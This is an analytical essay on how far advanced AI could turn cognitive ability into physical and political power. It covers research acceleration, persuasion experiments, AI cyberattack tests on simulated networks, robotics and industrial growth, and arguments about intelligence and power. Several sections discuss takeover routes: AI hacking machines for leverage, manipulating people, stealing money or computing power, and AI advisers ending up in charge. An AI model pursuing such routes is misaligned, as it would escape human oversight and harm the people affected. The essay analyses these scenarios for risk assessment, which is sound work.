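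Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it had not yet found a sustained doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July and agreeing with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models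 was low.

### Does the acceleration compound?

AI could double the pace of progress once, or it could make progress keep getting faster. In September, Cunningham, who also works at METR, and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution was strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Since AI does only part of the research, they multiply the return to research by how much more capable a model becomes when its algorithms are more efficient, and by how much more research gets done when models are more capable. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

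The calculation goes as follows.

1. The return to research is about 1.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort to keep the loop going, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI.
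5. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 is about 4).

By this estimate the loop has a bit more than half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is too high, because engineers tend to exaggerate the benefit and research also needs experiments, which faster engineers don't provide.

They also think the figure is rising, and the employees' later answers to METR suggest the same. The employees reported a twelvefold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, a doubling would put the gain per point above the threshold. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since it rests on informal polls and ignores the limits on experiments. But it shows how quickly a September estimate can go out of date. METR saw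 no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, though much of its reasoning about them is redacted.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making training more efficient, and those are the only abilities the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while AI remained mediocre at running a building site or negotiating a contract, unless the faster research also produced models that could learn such work from little experience.

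### Research or ordinary work?

The heads of several AI companies expect research to be AI's main benefit. Demis Hassabis has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects its effect on science to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but argue that automating ordinary work would add much more.

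Their argument starts from the small share of measured growth that comes from research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 points of that to private research and development, and about 0.4 points, or a fifth, to private and public research combined. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and other sources included better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company selling AI would therefore have a much bigger market in ordinary jobs than in research, especially since a firm keeps only part of the value of its discoveries.

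This is good evidence about where companies will sell AI, but weaker evidence about what AI could do. Research contributed a fifth of growth when a small part of the workforce did it. If digital workers multiplied research effort a thousandfold, its share of growth could be quite different. But they could also multiply ordinary labour a thousandfold, and with a return of 0.3, a thousand times as much accumulated research would raise output only eightfold.

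Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, because research needs a wide range of skills. This seems right for medicine but doubtful for AI research, which is mostly software work that AI companies have every reason to automate early. By August 2026 Claude was doing large parts of over 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index could complete fewer than one in six freelance projects to a client's satisfaction.

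The order matters for leverage. If AI takes on ordinary work before AI research, its effects will be spread across the economy, and people will notice them long before anyone has a dramatic scientific lead. In the reverse order, a small lead in models could grow into a large one while the developer still had few customers and the rest of the economy looked much as before. The developer would still need laboratories and factories to turn that lead into medicines or power stations. Erdil and Barnett expect that even then AI will speed up science mainly by doing the ordinary work around it, such as building the equipment that experiments need.

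## How a computer program gains effects in the physical world

A computer program can't move matter by itself. It sends signals, and their physical effect depends on who or what acts on them, just as an architect's plans depend on builders. If an AI designed a better medicine or power station, its developer would need someone or something to make it. AI could still have considerable physical power, because a general system could work through people, machines already connected to computers, robots, and factories that make more machines. But people can refuse, and both people and machines can fail, so a controller who needs more cooperation has less leverage.

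### Hiring and persuading people

The easiest way for software to affect the physical world is to pay people to do the work. Many businesses already serve customers they never meet. An agent with an email address and a budget could order steel from one firm, book a lorry from another and commission tests from a laboratory, all at their usual prices. It would need only the money and ordinary skill at writing and bookkeeping. A supplier could still ask who was paying, or turn down an order that looked odd.

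AI may be able to persuade people where money isn't enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

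AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them. They still lost, but when the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, the two sides did equally well. Persuasion also depended on how many checkable claims a persuader made. Accurate claims worked no better than false ones, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell them apart.

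In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional canvassers, hired from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

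These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. A controller needs only a few minutes of agreement to get somebody to sign for a parcel, but much more to build a loyal workforce. The participants were also paid to read the messages, while people outside a survey can simply stop reading. And giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than risking a job.

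### Telling novices what to do

A person who agrees to help must also be able to do the work. If AI could coach anybody through any job, its controller could replace scarce experts with whoever was available. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of coaching in a Massachusetts laboratory. They gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a series of tasks, such as growing human cells and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. About half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading language models of the time, with the usual safety filters off.

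| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no significant difference to completing the core sequence. It may have helped with growing cells, which the AI group also did about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached that point. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

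Part of the difficulty was that the work required tacit skill, which people can demonstrate but can't fully put into words. Seeing healthy cells, for example, is more useful than reading a description of them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, which a novice would struggle to notice. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it less useful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

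The trial is weaker evidence against AI coaching than the first row of the table suggests. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. A newer system that watched through a camera and interrupted at the first mistake might do much better, but nobody has reported a similar trial with 2026 models. For now, advice alone seems to help beginners modestly, and a controller with difficult physical work to do still needs people who know how to do it.

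### Machines that already take orders from computers

Software already controls a great deal of machinery. It opens valves in waterworks, routes power through electricity grids and steers cranes in container ports. If an owner connects a general AI system to such equipment, the system can affect the physical world immediately, without new robots, but only within the equipment's limits. For example, a computer-controlled milling machine can cut a new shape as soon as it receives the file, but somebody still has to load the metal and clear the jams.

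A system might also gain access to machines without their owners' permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can attack computer networks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later completed 73 per cent of them. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six and became the first model to clear both of AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The other network includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, so it is more relevant to physical effects.

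These were controlled tests on vulnerable networks, and AISI had given the model access and told it to attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A well-defended company might stop the same attack. But AI agents also got into real outside systems during 2026.

An attacker who breaks into a machine can only make it do things it is capable of doing. Someone who takes over a pumping station can stop the water, but can't make the pumps build anything. The station's staff can also switch to manual control or pull out a cable. Breaking into machines is therefore much more useful for disrupting the physical world than for producing things in it. Disruption can still give an attacker a great deal of leverage, since a city without water has to respond to whoever shut off the supply.

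### Why movement is hard

A program needs robots to do new physical work without people. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and now work so well that people don't notice how complex they are. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently and people find it hard, so they assumed it would be hard for machines too.

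Robots have also had less data to learn from. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text on the internet, but there was no similar record of physical skills such as gripping an egg. Even a video of someone doing it doesn't show how hard their fingers press. Developers have had to collect their own data, often by having people operate robots remotely. These collections are growing quickly, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement. That is about as long as a person is awake in 17 years, but it is still far less data than the text used to train language models.

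Small mistakes are also harder to undo in physical tasks. A language model can delete a bad sentence, but a robot that knocks over a glass has to clean up the spill. If a job takes ten steps, and the robot gets each right 95 per cent of the time but can't recover from an error, it will finish the job only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10).

### One model, many bodies

Until recently, most robots had software written for one machine and one job. Newer robots often run a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Since the starting model can already recognize a mug, developers use the recordings to teach it how to pick one up.

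Developers can let the same model control different robots by giving it a fixed number of outputs, enough for the robot with the most joints, and filling the unused ones with zeros. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model trained this way on a mixture of robots. Its test robots had wheels and two arms, but the model did much worse at household tasks when the developers removed recordings from other kinds of robot from its training data. This transfer between bodies lets a company reuse what one robot has learned when it builds the next.

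In *π0.7* (2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues report that a later version of their model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no training in folding laundry. It did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. A person could also talk the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the developers could then use that coaching to train it to do the job unaided. Because the company was testing its own product, these results are better evidence that skills can transfer than of how often they will transfer in other people's kitchens.

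*Cloak* (2026) points out that many models still need new recordings or extra software for each new robot. Some models that work on several arms have always used similar grippers. *Being-H0.5* (2026) reports transfer to a robot for which there were no recordings of the tasks, but with low success rates.

In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by training a model on varied robot arms. They generated a million different arms in simulation, after discarding the many designs that would hit themselves or couldn't grasp anything. The model receives a description of each arm's joints, including where they are in the camera's view and which way they turn, so it can work out movements that suit that arm. It succeeded in 63 per cent of simulated attempts on arms and in rooms that it had not trained on. On a real arm with an unfamiliar design, it picked up and placed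 objects in 13 of 20 attempts. The best competing model succeeded in seven, although it had trained on that kind of arm.

Some general language models can control robots. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) connects an unmodified version of Google's Gemini to simulated arms from three manufacturers, changing only the software for each arm's sensors and motors. On each arm, the system succeeded in 86 to 90 per cent of attempts at four tasks, such as stacking cubes. It passed an object from one arm to another in only one of 20 attempts.

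Walking skills seem to transfer between robot bodies more easily than hand skills. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a single controller generalised well to 12 humanoid robots it hadn't been trained on. But a robot also needs to handle objects to do most kitchen work.

### Unfamiliar homes and factories

A robot that works in its developer's laboratory may fail elsewhere because the light, the table and the mugs are different. In mid-2025, *SAFE* reported that most leading models succeeded 30 to 60 per cent of the time when given unfamiliar instructions without extra training. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the best model, which was broadly trained, succeeded about 72 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 58 per cent with new objects. A model without broad training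 fell from 48 per cent to 5 per cent. Broad training doesn't guarantee success, though, since two other broadly trained models succeeded only about 13 per cent of the time even in familiar conditions.

Training a robot-control model in more places helps it work in new ones. The developers of π0.5 recorded about 400 hours of robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, then tested the model in three new homes on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink. It consistently made progress on jobs that took two to five minutes. In tests in mock homes, a version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one trained in those same mock homes.

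A much larger test has since produced worse results. Between September and October 2026, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, ran robots at 124 real sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China and food courts. At each site, an operator made up a task using whatever was available, and two models attempted it in turn. The operator did not know which model was which. In a separate test, models designed for robots first trained on 100 human demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot in the same place.

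| | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| New tasks that operators rated easy (1–4 out of 10) | 30.7% |
| New tasks that operators rated hardest (9–10) | 0.4% |
| After demonstrations: best model on a cheap single arm | 82.4% |
| After demonstrations: best model on a research-grade single arm | 84% |
| After demonstrations: best model on a two-armed robot | 93.6% |
| After demonstrations: any model on a humanoid | 0% |

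No model succeeded in more than 13 per cent of attempts at any type of new task, whether stacking objects or using tools. The gap between easy and hard tasks may be slightly overstated, because operators rated difficulty during the same evaluation, and watching a robot fail could have influenced their ratings. Even so, succeeding at fewer than one in three easy tasks is poor. Nguyen and colleagues tested π0.5 but not its successor, so the best robot models may do somewhat better.

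General models did surprisingly well against models built for robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had no special training for the robots, but in 901 direct comparisons they made more progress 394 times and less progress 265 times. On average, Astra and Opus did better than their competitors and Grok did worse. In simulation, however, OmniAct, a very small model by current standards, beat Astra by 65 per cent to 41 on the same kinds of task. A general model doesn't yet replace a good model specialised in movement, but it could use one as a tool.

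The results after demonstrations are more encouraging for factories than for homes, because a factory can keep the light and the table the same and pay someone to demonstrate a task a hundred times. But a robot that succeeds 93.6 per cent of the time would still fail 64 times in every thousand, and someone has to clear up after it. Skill at one task is also a poor guide to skill at another. One model opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in a holder, while another put the marker away 88 per cent of the time but never opened the drawer. Robots' abilities are as uneven as those of language models, so a controller who relies on robots still needs people nearby.

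### Factories that build factories

If robots become good enough to build robots, their number can grow without a matching number of people. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that this could cause runaway growth in physical industry, much as automated AI research might in software. They expect it to happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. Physical output rises tenfold within a few years.
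2. Robots replace the workers. Robot factories, with everything that supplies them, can then build a copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale up, which could be much faster again.

The first stage relies on AI's advice for a tenfold rise, but in the biology trial, advice improved success by a factor of perhaps 1.4. Coaching people is easier in a factory because the work repeats and experienced colleagues are on hand. AI could also reorganise production and free office workers to move to the shop floor. A tenfold rise would have to come mostly from such changes rather than from coaching workers in manual tasks.

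The second stage depends on how quickly industry can reproduce itself. If a group of mines, power stations and factories needs no human workers and can build a copy of itself in a year, it can double in a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. The economy as a whole would take longer to double. If $2.50 of capital produces $1 a year and 5 per cent of the capital wears out annually, investing all output would give growth of 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. An automated industry could grow faster because it would not need houses, shops and schools, which make up much of a country's capital. Somebody would also have to choose to invest nearly all of its output in more machines.

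The third stage is much more speculative. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves in under an hour, but nobody has built an artificial equivalent that can make whatever its owner wants. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses a case for doubling every week and the natural resources that would limit it.

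### From a million robots to a billion

Suppose that a country has a million robots able to do most physical work, and that their number doubles every year. After ten years it would have 1,000,000 × 2^10, or slightly over a billion, which is roughly one robot for every eight people alive today. Even a small change in the doubling time would greatly change that total.

| Time to double | Robots after ten years | Years to reach a billion |
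|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.02 billion | 10 |
| Two years | 32 million | 20 |
| Three years | 10 million | 30 |

With a two-year doubling time, the country has only 32 million robots after ten years, about 3 per cent as many as with a one-year doubling time. A two-year delay before the first new factory opens matters less, because if the number of robots then doubled every year, the country would have 256 million at the end of the decade.

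Present growth is closest to the bottom row. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the output of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, exact movement of a joint. Reducers limit the production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times what manufacturers now make. Ten years of production at that limit would add five million robots. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

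### What a general system adds to a factory

Precision reducers also show why generality would matter. One narrow program could design a slightly better gear, and another could schedule the machines that cut it, but the shortage might have any of several causes. The supplier may have too few grinding machines, its new workers may set them up badly, or the gears may wear out early and half of them go to waste.

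A general system could redesign the robot's joint to use a gear that is easier to make, run the supplier's ordering and scheduling, show the new workers how to set up the machines, and trace the early wear to a fault in the steel. It could then use that finding to change the design again. Today those jobs belong to people in different companies, who may wait weeks for each other's answers and have reasons not to share what they know. A group of narrow programs would need somebody to carry information between them, especially when an unexpected fault appeared.

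The same ability would help with the next bottleneck. Once reducers were plentiful, motors or electricity might run short, and the controller could put the same system to work on that. This is the best reason to expect an industrial explosion to go faster than the growth of robot factories so far, although the system would still have to wait for the new grinding machines to arrive.

### What cannot be hurried

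Energy would probably limit the number of robots before bulk materials did. A billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would contain 60 million tonnes of material, equal to about 3 per cent of the world's annual steel production. If each robot drew 500 watts around the clock, together they would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's present electricity generation. Building the robots would take further energy in mines and factories. Each doubling of the number of robots would double the demand, so generating capacity would have to grow too.

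Some experiments also take a fixed time. Engineers who want to know whether a bearing survives 10,000 hours of use have to run it for nearly 14 months. They can test a thousand designs at once, and they can learn something sooner by overloading the bearing, but an overloaded bearing may fail for a different reason. In biology, cells take time to divide, and testing whether a drug causes harm after five years takes five years. Better reasoning can help researchers choose experiments well and so run fewer of them, but it does much less to shorten the experiments that are still necessary.

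Tacit skill may be an easier obstacle to overcome. People produced the RoboColosseum demonstrations by moving robots remotely, without having to explain in words what they were doing. A skilled worker could pass on a grip or a turn of the wrist in the same way, and every suitable robot could then learn from the recording. But the worker has to agree to make the recording, and may have less bargaining power once it exists.

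## How far intelligence yields power

A skilled worker can delay an AI's controller by refusing to record a task, even if the AI knows far more than the worker. This complicates the argument, because every step assumes that more cognitive ability brings more control over what happens. If greater ability often doesn't bring greater control, a very capable system might give its controller only modest leverage.

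### Human dominance

People control their surroundings on a scale that no other species approaches. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open pit in Utah, as examples. It attributes this control to human cognitive abilities, combined with inherited culture and technology. It also argues that these abilities are far from a hard limit, because a brain has a fixed number of cells, a small supply of energy and slow signals.

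Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire others. For example, people could live in the Arctic by making coats, without having to evolve thick fur as polar bears did. The human population was perhaps a few hundred thousand some 70,000 years ago and is now over eight billion. The survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide to do with the forests where chimpanzees live.

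This is good evidence that a large difference in general ability can matter a great deal. But it compares whole species, one of which has had tens of thousands of years to accumulate culture, so it is much weaker evidence about how much a firm or program gains from being somewhat cleverer than its rivals.

### Six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists six kinds of work that would be especially useful for gaining power. An AI that far surpassed people at one of them would have what he calls a cognitive superpower:

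- making AI systems, including itself, more intelligent;
- planning to reach distant goals against opposition;
- persuading and manipulating people;
- breaking into computers;
- inventing new technology;
- doing work that earns money.

Bostrom thinks any of these six abilities could lead to the others. An AI that excelled at improving AI could make itself better at the other five. One that excelled only at planning might get its developers to focus on improving it, and one that was good at hacking could steal money or computing power.

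This works only if the next step needs nothing beyond thought or what thought can obtain. Stolen money is of little use for buying chips if nobody will sell them to an anonymous buyer. Results from present systems suggest that the conversion is far from automatic. AI can now complete most of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, yet it still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But Anthropic's models are already skilled enough at programming to do much of the company's AI research, which is Bostrom's most direct route, though people still supervise it.

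### Cortés and his allies

A small advantage may sometimes be enough to gain a great deal of power. In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo described three conquests that began within thirty years of each other. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within two years had defeated an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting he had promised would be peaceful, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

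Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain conquests like Cortés's in Mexico. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, taught them to use it and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, and knew when they could break a promise and whom they could turn against the rulers. By analogy, an AI would not need godlike technology to take power. A human faction with better AI advisers might defeat the others, and the advisers might end up in charge.

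The usual objection is that disease explains these conquests. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, credits smallpox as much as arms and strategy for the fall of the Aztec capital. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* adds that a civil war and an epidemic had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that it came only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it had no part in Afonso's success. This shows that disease can't be the whole explanation. But an epidemic and a revolt make a ruler easier to beat, so the American cases are a poor guide to what a small force can do in a stable country.

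The objection about allies seems more serious. For the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Leverage, as defined here, depends on how much cooperation an actor needs. Cortés needed a great deal, and he was good at getting it from people he later betrayed.

There is also no reason to think the conquerors were more intelligent than their opponents. Kokotajlo himself attributes their advantage to experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Portugal had been seizing African ports for over a century. The precedent therefore supports the idea that know-how can overcome greater numbers. A general AI would still have to acquire that know-how through reading or practice.

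### Clever people without power

Some definitions of intelligence already include power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and personal intelligence would not replace that legitimacy.

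In Cunningham's summary, the economist Tyler Cowen similarly argues that the value of intelligence must be limited because IQ is only loosely correlated with wages. But people's IQs fall within a fairly narrow range, and a weak correlation within that range does not rule out a large effect outside it. For example, height may be a poor guide to pay among professional basketball players, but they would still beat a team of ten-year-olds.

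Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a country's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. The comparison between countries is shaky, since wealth also pays for the schools and food that raise test scores. If it holds, though, intelligence produces power mostly in large groups. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce. One reader replied that a single AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and run as thousands of cooperating copies, which no person can do.

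Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and most of what people can do comes from the tools, books and institutions around them. This is a good argument against the idea that an isolated mind could think its way to world domination, but a weaker one against AI agents gaining power, because they can use the internet, other people's software and the many businesses that will fill their orders.

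### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. A test can show what a system is capable of, but how much power that brings depends on factors such as who may use the system, what it is connected to and which laws apply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, and want policy to focus on how people deploy AI.

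Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for skill at forecasting elections, so they are unlikely to have reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology. They think a trained team with simple software can already extract almost all the information in the available data.

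Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion looks weaker since an experiment in which AI raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, although giving a few pence is only a small sacrifice. They might reply that canvassers with AI would do as well as AI alone, because they don't think AI is more intelligent than people who use it. Even if that is true, it would do little to limit leverage, because whoever controlled the best system would be competing with people who had a worse one or none.

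### Systems that nobody can predict

Some outcomes are hard to control because they are hard to foresee. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its original size. The forecast is then useful for about ten days, since 2^10 is 1,024. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would extend that to about 20 days, and a 30-day forecast would need measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

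In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments and computers can extend this limit a little, but some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. It would then be harder for an AI to manipulate a particular person precisely and for long. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes the more general argument that, past some point, extra intelligence brings little benefit in an unpredictable environment.

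Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that an agent doesn't have to predict what it can manage in other ways. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but she keeps it in parts of the table where she can control it. People build roofs so they don't need to know next month's weather. Managing an unpredictable system requires frequent observation and a way to intervene, so it favours an actor with many sensors and workers over one that is only highly intelligent.

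### A short-lived species

Klotz argues that humans are the dominant species, but he also raises an objection to valuing that dominance. Cyanobacteria have existed for at least 2.7 billion years and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Mass extinctions did not spare the cleverest animals. When an asteroid hit 66 million years ago, small animals that ate many kinds of food and could burrow or live in water were more likely to survive. Klotz also argues that humans are the only species whose way of life threatens its own existence. They built nuclear weapons about 10,000 years after they took up farming. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI, one whose goals matched human values, could bring similar dangers, because the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to foresee the results.

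The comparison of lifespans is not quite fair, because horseshoe crabs are a whole lineage and *Homo sapiens* is one species. As Klotz acknowledges, no species able to deflect an asteroid has yet faced one. His argument is also about whether intelligence helps a species last, not whether it brings power. A species that can destroy itself with its own inventions has a great deal of power, while horseshoe crabs are safe from that danger because they can't do much to the world. Klotz's evidence therefore supports the premise that intelligence brings power.

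### What limits a problem

Whether intelligence brings power depends on the problem. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would help if everything else stayed the same. More intelligence helps only where a lack of it is limiting progress, just as more pilots help an air force only if it has planes for them to fly. Amodei's list of other obstacles suggests a rough way to sort problems.

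| What limits progress | Example | What more thought can add |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Finding a mathematical proof or a flaw in a program | A great deal |
| Data | Choosing between physical theories that fit every known result | Better experiments, but no answer without them |
| Time | Learning whether a drug causes harm after five years | Fewer wasted trials, but hardly any shorter ones |
| Physical law | Forecasting a storm two months ahead | Very little |
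| Human consent | Replacing an air traffic control system | Better plans and arguments, though others still decide |

Narayanan gives a similar list in his talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. He distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and tasks with intrinsic limits, such as writing, where presumably even a perfect author could not be a thousand times better than a very good one. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

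Problems can move from one row to another. Finding the shape of a protein used to depend on slow experiments. After decades, scientists had collected enough shapes that finding the rest became largely a computing problem, which AlphaFold could solve. Amodei expects AI to get around many such obstacles over time, for example by designing better instruments. But AlphaFold needed those decades of data first, and some obstacles will remain. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy so well that anything a superintelligence built would probably be something humans had at least considered. Even so, building something humans have tried and failed to build, such as a practical fusion plant, would be a large gain.

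The need for other people's consent is the obstacle that matters most for leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions. They are right that intelligence doesn't make an institution disappear. However, whoever controls a general AI needs some people's consent only because they need those people's work, which the AI could do instead. They would still need other kinds of consent, such as a building permit, unless they could change the law or ignore it.

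### Chess without a knight

Chess can show how far skill makes up for a lack of resources, because one player can start with fewer pieces. In a discussion of *Why I'm Sceptical of Foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that any program could beat an average player who had an extra queen, which is worth about nine pawns.

Chess programs can now beat strong players despite starting with a piece missing, at least in fast games. Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained for such games regularly beat club players when starting without a queen, and have beaten grandmasters when starting without a knight. They win partly by keeping the position complicated until their opponent makes a mistake. People do better when they have more time to think. In a slower match in 2016, the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, smaller handicaps and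 won by only 2½ to 1½.

In fast chess games, a huge advantage in skill makes up for being down roughly a knight against an expert or a queen against an amateur. Some disadvantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. Even a perfect player with only a king will lose to an opponent who has a king and queen and knows a technique that beginners can learn in an afternoon.

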